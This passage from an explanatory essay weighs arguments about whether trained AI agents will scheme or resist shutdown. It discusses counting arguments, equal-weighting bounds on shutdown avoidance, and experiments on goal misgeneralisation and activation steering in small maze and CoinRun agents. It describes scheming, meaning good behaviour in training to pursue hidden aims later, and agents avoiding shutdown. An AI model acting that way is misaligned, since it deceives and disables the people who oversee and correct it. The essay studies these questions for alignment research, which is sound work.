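The same dispute arose over scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that training will probably produce schemers because a very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, while a well-behaved system needs fairly specific goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that an argument of the same form would show that neural networks never generalise.

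Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the 992 examples can give any answer to the remaining 99,999,008 problems, and one picked at random would get only about 5,000 of them right. The trained network generalised to new problems. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fit the examples but fail on other problems, yet they usually generalise better.

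Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do this. The classifiers were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the one it found.

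Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one-half. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the same theme, uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

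| How we choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the edge | 1/3 |
| A random point along a random radius, as the chord's midpoint | 1/2 |
| A random point anywhere in the disc, as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. We face the same kind of problem when choosing whether to count policies or goals in the shutdown example.

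A reader of the 2026 post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost *any* reasonable space of goals. The post's author answered with an analogy. Of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would produce one with legs, but evolution produces legs quite reliably. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, which gets weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train their systems. That seems more sensible than the claim of "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title.

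One way to reject counting for behaviour but keep it for goals is to apply indifference only to whatever explains everything else, as the philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested. If a network had a separate slot for its goal, and the rest of it pursued whatever the slot contained, the goal would explain the behaviour and we could count goals. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to build such a slot, because a system that can serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that it never uses for its actual task.

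They also argue that an explicit internal objective need not become the goal of the whole system. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considers enough plans, it will find one that scores well only because the classifier is mistaken, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. The system then follows a bad plan, but it doesn't strategically try to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that a system's behaviour need not be aimed at improving its internal score, though it leaves open whether more capable systems could pursue such a score strategically.

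Carlsmith replied that we still have to assign probabilities somehow. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give substantial probability to his having chosen a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that last week, in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, Bob played golf. We would have guessed wrong about that outing by counting venues, but that gives us little reason to change our minds about the restaurant. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how neural networks behave, and that learning that it rarely happens does not by itself make scheming unlikely.

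Carlsmith is right that we can reject equal weights without knowing which weights to use instead. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, but the failure of an argument *for* scheming cannot justify a figure that low. Justifying it would take positive evidence about inductive bias, which their essay only sketches briefly.

But the golf analogy understates the relevance of evidence about how networks generalise. What an agent does with its goal in a new situation depends on how it generalises, so this evidence is closer to learning that Bob went out of his way to eat Mexican food in another city. Carlsmith accepts that such evidence could quickly outweigh the count. So far, we have learned that networks strongly favour functions with some regular structure. This makes the vast number of goals that look like noise less likely, but it doesn't favour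 "go to the cheese" over "go to the corner", which is just as regular.

### Weights that reflect training

Some defenders of counting, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that we should count settings of the network's parameters instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count does not predict that networks will overfit. There is some evidence that training finds a function with a probability that roughly matches the share of settings that produce it. Turner agrees that this count is better, but points out that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to estimate what share of it leads to scheming. For the same reason, nobody can estimate what share leads to resistance to shutdown.

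We can still work out what any new set of weights would have to satisfy. Take a goal θ that favours shutdown, and let r(θ) be the combined probability of its n swapped versions divided by the probability of θ itself. A swapped goal that does not fit the training data has probability zero. Let r̄ be the average of r(θ) over all goals that favour shutdown, giving each goal weight in proportion to its probability. This average takes the place of cn in the earlier bound, where c was the lowest ratio between the probabilities of a swapped goal and its original. Leaving out ties,

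P(agent avoids shutdown) ≥ r̄ / (1 + r̄)

If the goals are weighted equally and all the swapped goals fit the training data, r̄ equals n, which gives n/(n + 1) as before. Even with unequal weights, the theorem guarantees that avoidance is more likely than not if r̄ is above 1.

A bias towards simplicity can push r̄ far below 1. Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, and that θ is a simple goal such as "shut down when asked". We can describe a swapped version as θ with an exception, in which shutdown trades places with one particular state. Picking out one of n states takes about log₂ n bits, and stating that there is an exception might take 10 more. Each swapped goal is then 1,024n times less likely than θ. There are n of them, so n cancels out and r(θ) is about 0.001. Under these weights, adding states no longer strengthens the guarantee, which stays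 at about 0.1%.

For goals that look like noise, r(θ) is still about n, because a rearranged version is no more complicated than the original. The guarantee therefore depends on how the probability of shutting down is split between simple goals about compliance and arbitrary goals that happen to favour shutdown. The table assumes nine qualifying states.

| Share of the shutdown-favouring probability on compliance goals | r̄ | Guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown |
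|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 8% |

These figures are minimums. An agent in the last row could still be nearly certain to resist shutdown if training also favours a simple goal that conflicts with shutdown, such as "finish the task". To find out, we would have to compare the two simple goals directly, which the swaps do not help us do.

Training history also belongs in the weights. In the 2023 exchange, Krakovna said that the result was not meant for language models. Turner at first saw no assumption that excluded them, but then accepted that one feature of their training does. When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Belrose and Pope describe training of this kind as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the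 prior and the reward acts as evidence. For two possible responses a and b to the same prompt, the ideal result is

new odds of a over b = old odds × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model chose to shut down rather than carry on with odds of 9 to 1, and both responses earn the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If carrying on earns 3β more, the chance of shutting down falls from 90% to about 31%. Equal weighting plays no part in this calculation, because the earlier stage of training supplies the starting odds. Real networks complicate it, since training on one prompt also changes the responses to others.

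One argument for survival does not depend on how strongly training favours some goals over others, because its proof does not assume that outcomes are interchangeable. If, as in Tarsney's idealisation, an agent could get the results of shutdown by staying on and doing nothing, then no goal about those results can make shutdown strictly better.

The argument fails if the agent cares about something that only shutting down can provide, such as having done what it was asked. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it but drops it when told to, because it prefers obeying its owner to eating. An agent with a similar preference would not get the same outcome by staying on and doing nothing, since it would have ignored the request. Whether training produces such a preference, and whether the preference persists despite the reward for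 finishing a task, depends on the training and has to be tested experimentally.

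## Experiments on the goals small agents learn

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in trained networks. Since then, researchers have retrained similar agents hundreds of times with different random seeds, examined the internal workings of one of the original networks, and tried to prevent the failure by choosing training levels more carefully. Most of these agents only navigate mazes, but training them takes little compute, so experimenters can see which of the many goals compatible with their training they learn.

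### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

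An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent with an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed visible coins less often than this agent missed invisible ones, so either the coin attracted them somewhat or they were better at getting through the levels. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun test and also found that more varied training prevented it.

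During training, the wall was always at the right-hand end, so the goals "move right" and "go to the wall" fit equally well. To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it continued through to the other side.

Training also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the actor, the part that picks the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When an agent ran through the wall, the estimate typically peaked just to the left of the wall and then fell as the agent carried on. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and the actor kept moving right. Although the actor and critic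 share most of their network and learned from the same rewards, anyone who inferred the learned goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Cheese, keys and coloured lines

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a maze where the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. Afterwards, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within increasingly large regions around the corner. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

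In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. It probably collected the surplus keys because picking up keys had so often led to reward. This behaviour looks a little like the hoarding of resources that the power-seeking theorems predict, but in the theorems agents acquire resources because they are useful for many goals.

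The last maze experiment tested whether agents would follow colour or shape. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line were given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and they went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds, which set things like the network's starting weights.

Ten seeds were too few. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They first fixed a flaw in the original test, in which shrinking the image for the network had made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested each in 1,000 mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the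 yellow gem to a red line, though several capable agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The network receives colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green grid will prefer a green line to a yellow gem, but a yellow gem to a red line. This is because a green line looks just like the training line in that grid, while a red line hardly shows up. An agent that relies on the red grid will do the opposite. Much of the apparent preference for colour or shape therefore comes from an arbitrary choice of grid during training. That choice doesn't fully explain the preferences, since on plain black backgrounds an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of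 the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents turn up once in 512 runs, an experimenter who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

### A longer episode and a bad guide

In the experiments above, the designers changed the objects in the environment. Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can create an unfamiliar situation just by running for longer. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

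One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which had never earned it any reward, when it could have been collecting apples. It still collected some apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent, because its training included periods without monsters.

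The training data distinguished the two goals, because the agent earned reward for apples and none for shields. A perfect learner could have worked out that shields were only a means. But a policy that overvalued shields still did well for the first 25 steps, so training did little to correct it.

In the misleading guide example, researchers had trained an agent, with no intention of producing a failure, to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed that bot too. It could see that its rewards were increasingly negative, so it had the information it needed to stop and explore. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got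 stuck, which is a loss of competence rather than a misgeneralised goal.

Neither paper estimates how common the problem is, and we can't estimate it from their experiments. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and Langosco and colleagues built their test levels to separate two goals. The experiments show only that ordinary training can produce competent agents with the wrong goal.

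### Choosing levels adversarially

If a few unusual levels can fix the problem, a training method that searches for them would help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimise its regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those.

When unusual levels are rare, a corner-seeking mouse loses little return on average, so ordinary training may not correct it. An adversary can choose unusual levels every time, and on those the mouse may lose its whole return.

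The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the agent's expected regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels from the same environment, including whatever mixture it meets after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for an adversary that always finds the worst mixture, and show that the bound weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect.

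Practical adversaries have to search for high-regret levels. One method keeps a store of randomly generated levels where regret seemed high and trains the agent on them again. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training on random levels failed until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL succeeded in all three test environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was unusual, provided that it could calculate the true regret.

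That proviso matters because calculating the true regret requires solving every level exactly. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's return with the best return it has achieved on the level. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary random training. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero even though it has missed two chests, so the adversary passes over the levels that the agent most needs to train on.

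The methods also failed when training contained no unusual levels, unless the random changes could create some. They assume that the reward is correct on unusual levels, where designers may never have checked it. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) covers the case where designers have unusual levels but no rewards for them. Its agent trained on levels with the coin at the right, then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information for those levels. The paper reports that the agent generalised correctly.

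Minimax regret is the best-supported remedy for these small environments, but it can only cover situations that designers can build or generate. It would help with shutdown if designers could put realistic shutdown requests into training and score the agent's responses reliably. If the agent could tell staged requests from real ones, the guarantee would still not cover its responses to the real ones, because they would not be among the levels the adversary searched.

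### What one maze network learned

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze-solving networks. The first was trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with it somewhere in the top-right 2×2 region, and so on up to 15×15. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of the 5×5 network. Turner's cheese example in the 2023 exchange with Krakovna is based on the same network.

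The network was tested on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse it controlled had to choose, at some fork, between the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it went to the corner or reached neither.

Which way it went was partly predictable. Anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model with three distances as inputs was right 82.4% of the time:

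- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is odd, because a mouse has to walk around walls, and an agent with a fixed liking for cheese should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. I would not put much weight on this, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and in several of the other networks that distance had no effect or the opposite effect. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it.

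The training reward was the same for all fifteen networks, and only the placement of the cheese varied. The 1×1 and 2×2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area. The placement of objects in training can therefore redirect the training process, just as the reward function can.

Others have since examined the same network. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the mouse still headed for the top right, with a probability of over 80% of moving up. Their evidence comes from a handful of mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* found channels in the network that indicate the direction to move. These channels pointed to the cheese when it was in the usual region, but often pointed to the top right when it was elsewhere.

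### Editing the network

The network processes an image of the maze in stages. About halfway through, it has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found eleven channels with high values at the location of the cheese.

To check that the channels affected behaviour, they replaced the values in all eleven with values from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when the cheese was in a different place. So the channels mostly carry information about the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little about other things too.

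Then they edited the channels directly. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this, they took the shortest path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all eleven. If every move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has only a 1.3% chance of following the whole path without a wrong move, or 2.6% at 0.695, though it can still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

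The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway.

They also tried a broader edit. They ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting it produced the same behaviour as hiding the cheese. A difference calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. These edits seem to change whether or where the network registers cheese, not how much the mouse is drawn to it. If so, redirecting the mouse by editing a channel is a lot like moving the cheese.

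### Later attempts to redirect agents

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with several targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. In a test maze without locks, where the keys were useless, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. For the red key, the best result from the same layer was 52%.

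This network used the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation. Strongly negative values marked the areas the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each item, so adding a constant to these values probably makes the network behave as if it were at a later stage of the game. The thesis found no good way to predict which number would lead to which target. Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network.

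Editing activations can also fail completely. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to steer it towards one of them. A common method is to average the activations from runs along each route, subtract the other route's average from the preferred route's, and add the difference to the network's activations. This failed because the network receives the same input at the fork whichever route it then takes, so its activations are the same and the difference is zero. Further along, the activations differ only because the agent is already on one route or the other.

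Their own method scores each run with a new, temporary reward. It then calculates how a small change to the activations would have altered the probability of each move, and counts moves that led to high scores more heavily. The result is a fixed set of numbers to add to the activations, and the network's weights do not change.

| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
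|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 41% | 52% |
| Poupart and colleagues' method | 82% | 83% |
| Retraining the weights | 86% | 92% |

The maze network was easier to steer by comparing activations because the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses a path. Moving the cheese changes the activations at the fork, and that change can be copied. When two routes look the same from the fork, a preference between them produces no such change in the activations there.

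### Why this is a different kind of retargetability

Mini and colleagues call the network's representations of its goal "retargetable". This is close to Flint's original use of the word for his vase-carrying robot, but in the theorems the word describes the process that produces the network. An edit changes a single finished network and depends on what that network learned in training. The eleven channels are useful because this network learned to go to cheese in places where it had never found any. The same edit might do nothing in the 1×1 network, which ignored distant cheese.

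Neither property implies the other. A training process could respond perfectly to changes in reward and still produce networks that nobody knows how to edit.

We can still apply the formal definition to edits by treating the target square as the parameter. Suppose an edit aimed at the top right sends the mouse there, and an edit aimed at the bottom right also sends it to the top right, as usually happened in the copying test. Swapping the two targets then never sends the mouse to the bottom right, so the network is not retargetable in that direction. Training has left the network with a tendency to send the mouse to the top right, which these edits cannot easily override.

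Poupart and colleagues' method is a mixed case because it takes a reward function and returns a modified agent. When they reversed the preferred route, the agent's behaviour reversed too. Turner proposed this kind of swap test for training processes. But there is only one route on each side, so the counting theorem guarantees only that, for each route, at least half of every orbit favours that route or neither.

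### Comparison with a random draw

Mini and colleagues' results directly test the equal-weighting assumption, which implied that a mouse on a small grid would almost always refuse the cheese beside it. Suppose the cheese is at a dead end in a maze with 300 open squares, outside the region where it lay in training. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the same reasoning gives a mouse next to the cheese at most a 1 in 300 chance of eating it, ignoring ties. The mouse controlled by the real network ate the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that offered a choice.

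The error comes from treating the reward for cheese in one maze as unrelated to the reward for cheese in another, when training had taught the network something about cheese in general. The theorem still applies, since the mazes meet its conditions on which states the agent can reach.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents deviate from a random draw just as clearly. If an agent always went to one of the two objects, and its goal assigned rewards independently in every maze, it would choose the gem in about 500 of 1,000 mazes, with a standard deviation of about 16. Their threshold for a full preference is 800 mazes, about 19 standard deviations above that average. Most of the agents in the first experiment strongly preferred the gem.

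Equal weights predict better if we apply them to the right short list. On black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, as we would expect if training were equally likely to settle on either colour grid. Many agents had no strong preference, much like the linear model that gave half its weight to each of two features. The even split disappeared with textured backgrounds, however, and the experimenters had to train the agents to find out that colour grids belonged on the list.

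The agents in these experiments learned goals involving directions, places, colours and objects that went together with reward in training. They often learned several such goals at once, and the goals' relative strength depended on the details of the training levels. Brown and Young found that the order of training tasks also matters. A defender of the shutdown theorem could accept all this and argue that shutdown is different because it resembles nothing the agent met in training. That is reasonable, but the defender would then have to give up equal weighting as a general account of how agents generalise and provide a separate argument for the case of shutdown.

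### Agents with nothing to avoid

None of the mazes can settle that case. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of time or, in some games, dies. The agent cannot extend the time limit, and there is no operator who might ask it to stop. A mouse that wanders past the cheese keeps the episode going, but it would also do this if it were only heading for the corner, so we can't tell from its path whether staying active influenced its behaviour.

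An experimenter could add a trapdoor that ends the episode and see whether the mouse avoids it, but the result would be hard to interpret. If the trapdoor were red, an agent that finds its goal through the red grid might run straight to it, and one that relies on the green grid might not detect it. Neither response would show whether the agent is disposed to avoid being switched off, because it can't learn what a trapdoor does until it has fallen through one. If the designers let it learn this in training, the trapdoor would no longer test its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

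The shutdown theorem is about an agent that understands a new situation well enough to act optimally in it on the first visit. The maze networks are far less capable than that, and the one Mini and colleagues studied sometimes reached neither of its two usual destinations. The networks also have no memory between steps, so they cannot carry out a plan that depends on remembering earlier events.

Small agents can be useful for a more modest test if designers let them choose how long to run. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues propose a reward function that trains agents to pursue their goals effectively for any given episode length but to choose at random between different lengths, so that they have no reason to resist an early end. Such an experiment can show whether training can instil this pattern, but not what an agent would do by default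 if its training had never covered shutdown. Testing that requires systems that already know what shutdown is.

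## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Researchers trained the maze and CoinRun agents, then watched them in new levels to find out what they had learned. Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. They also trained many of their agents in two stages, with a different goal in each, to see how far a second reward redirects an agent that already has preferences.

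### Mazes with two objects

Each maze is an 8×8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent has to reach a goal object in the maze. During training the object is a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring, in black, red or blue, so there are twelve possible goals. Some agents trained on a single goal. Others then trained on a second goal, starting from the network the first stage produced. In some runs the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. Brown and Young's first analysis covers 108 agents, and their second covers 298.

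For the tests, they added the colour green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed each pair in mazes and recorded how often each agent reached one object, the other or neither. From these rates they calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. If one object is 400 points ahead of another, the agent should choose it ten times out of eleven. Reaching neither object is treated as a third option with a score of zero, so an agent will usually ignore an object with a negative score.

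A single list of scores can describe an agent's preferences only if they are coherent. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no list would fit. Brown and Young calculated scores from three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Although the scores are only an observer's description of the agent, they identified the preferred object in 89.73% of these pairs, excluding those where the agent had little or no preference. If the equal-weighting assumption were true, the agents would have no stable ranking of objects.

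### What the agents preferred

Shape usually affected preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross had a much stronger preference for crosses than for red objects. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least effect, probably because the maze walls are black too. Most agents ignored most of the 24 objects, but those trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes pursued more of them.

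Goals from the first stage of training persisted. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. To check whether this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher at the end of training than they did in agents that had never trained on them.

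Existing values also blocked new ones. An agent that learned to reach one red object and then trained on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of two goals could therefore matter a lot when they shared a feature, though Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

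The training curves suggest a reason for the blocking. An agent's reward often drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly. Sometimes it doesn't drop at all, because the new goal has a feature that the agent already pursues. An agent that goes to anything red will reach the red cross and get its reward without learning anything about crosses.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a similar effect within a single stage of training. A small network had to separate two classes of points that differed both horizontally and vertically. When a slight shift in the points made the horizontal difference enough to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Once a network can classify an example using one feature, that example contributes little to further learning, so the remaining signal may be too weak to teach the network a second feature.

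### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. It describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The object's own colour and shape have an entry of 1, and the rest are 0. The object's value to the agent is

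v = φ · Sw

The saliency matrix, S, is a fixed table that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects the others. Values are linear in the features, so a red cross is worth whatever red is worth plus whatever a cross is worth. If a maze contains objects a and b, the agent reaches a with probability

e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

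The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

The simulated training changes w in the direction that most increases the probability of reaching the goal. This alone would increase the goal's value without limit, so the method includes a term that favours some randomness in the agent's choices, and the value settles at a fixed target. If there is no distractor, every change is in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and we can calculate the end result in one step:

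w_new = w_old + (target − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ

Here v_old is the goal's value before this stage of training, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in Sᵀφ. The settings of w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and the formula projects w onto that surface, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training projects the result of the first onto the surface for the second goal.

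For example, suppose every shape has a saliency of 2, every colour has a saliency of 1, no feature affects another, and the target value is 5. An agent starts with w at zero and trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ is 1 for red and 2 for cross, and the sum of the squares is 1² + 2² = 5. The goal's value has to rise from 0 to 5, so training adds 5/5 = 1 times Sᵀφ to w. To get the values, we multiply by the saliencies again, which makes red worth 1 and a cross worth 4. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent then goes for the blue cross with probability

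e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + 1) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94%

Shape is twice as salient as colour but ends up worth four times as much, because saliency is a factor both when the agent learns and when it assigns value.

With the same invented numbers, we can calculate what a second stage of training does.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
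| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 | 0 |

If the agent trains on a blue diamond first, the second stage leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged. The blue diamond and the red cross are both worth 5, so the agent is equally likely to go for either.

If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so the value of the red cross has to rise by only 4 to reach 5. Red rises to 1.8 and cross to 3.2, instead of the 4 that cross would reach without the first stage. The red diamond is now worth 5.8 and the red cross 5, so the agent chooses its old goal over its new one about 69% of the time. When the goals share a shape instead of a colour, the blocking is stronger, and red ends up worth only 0.2.

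Psychologists describe a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light may learn little about a tone later added to the light. The usual explanation is that animals learn from the difference between what they expect and what happens, and the light already leads them to expect food. In the projection formula, each change is likewise proportional to the gap between the target and the goal's current value. The animal evidence is mixed, and some later experiments failed to find the effect.

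### How well the method predicts

The method has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 in the saliency matrix, one for the target and one for the starting value of w. Brown and Young fitted one set of these numbers to all 298 agents. The fitted matrix helps explain the agent that preferred red objects to diamonds. When an agent trains on a red cross, about two-thirds of the added value goes to the shape, but when it trains on a red diamond, slightly less than half does.

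Brown and Young compared the method with several alternatives. The table gives the average error of the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Version | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Pairs of features can have their own value, but learning one feature does not affect others | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
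| Learning one feature does not affect others | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal probability | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

When Brown and Young held back a quarter of the training sequences at a time and predicted those, the full method's error was almost the same, at 0.1532. The method also did well on agents trained with distractors when fitted only to agents trained without them. On the data used for fitting, it identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference, compared with 77.28% for the version that uses only the last stage. The full method's figure falls to 79.03% if we ignore how often the agent reached neither object, probably because this adds pairs that the agent seldom pursued.

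Values fitted directly to each agent's observed choices still leave an error of 0.0921. The full method closes 79% of the gap between the error from equal probabilities and that limit, compared with 78% for the version that ignores the order of training stages and 59% for the version that uses only the last stage. An observer therefore needs to know which goals an agent has trained on, but gains little from knowing their order.

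The second column shows a larger effect of order. Agents with one stage of training have no order or earlier stage to ignore, so the three versions should be the same model after fitting to these agents. Any difference in their errors on two-stage agents must then come from how they treat training history. On this test, ignoring the order increases the error by 9%. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains a fairly small part of the variation, and that their method may not capture it fully.

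### What a second reward can change

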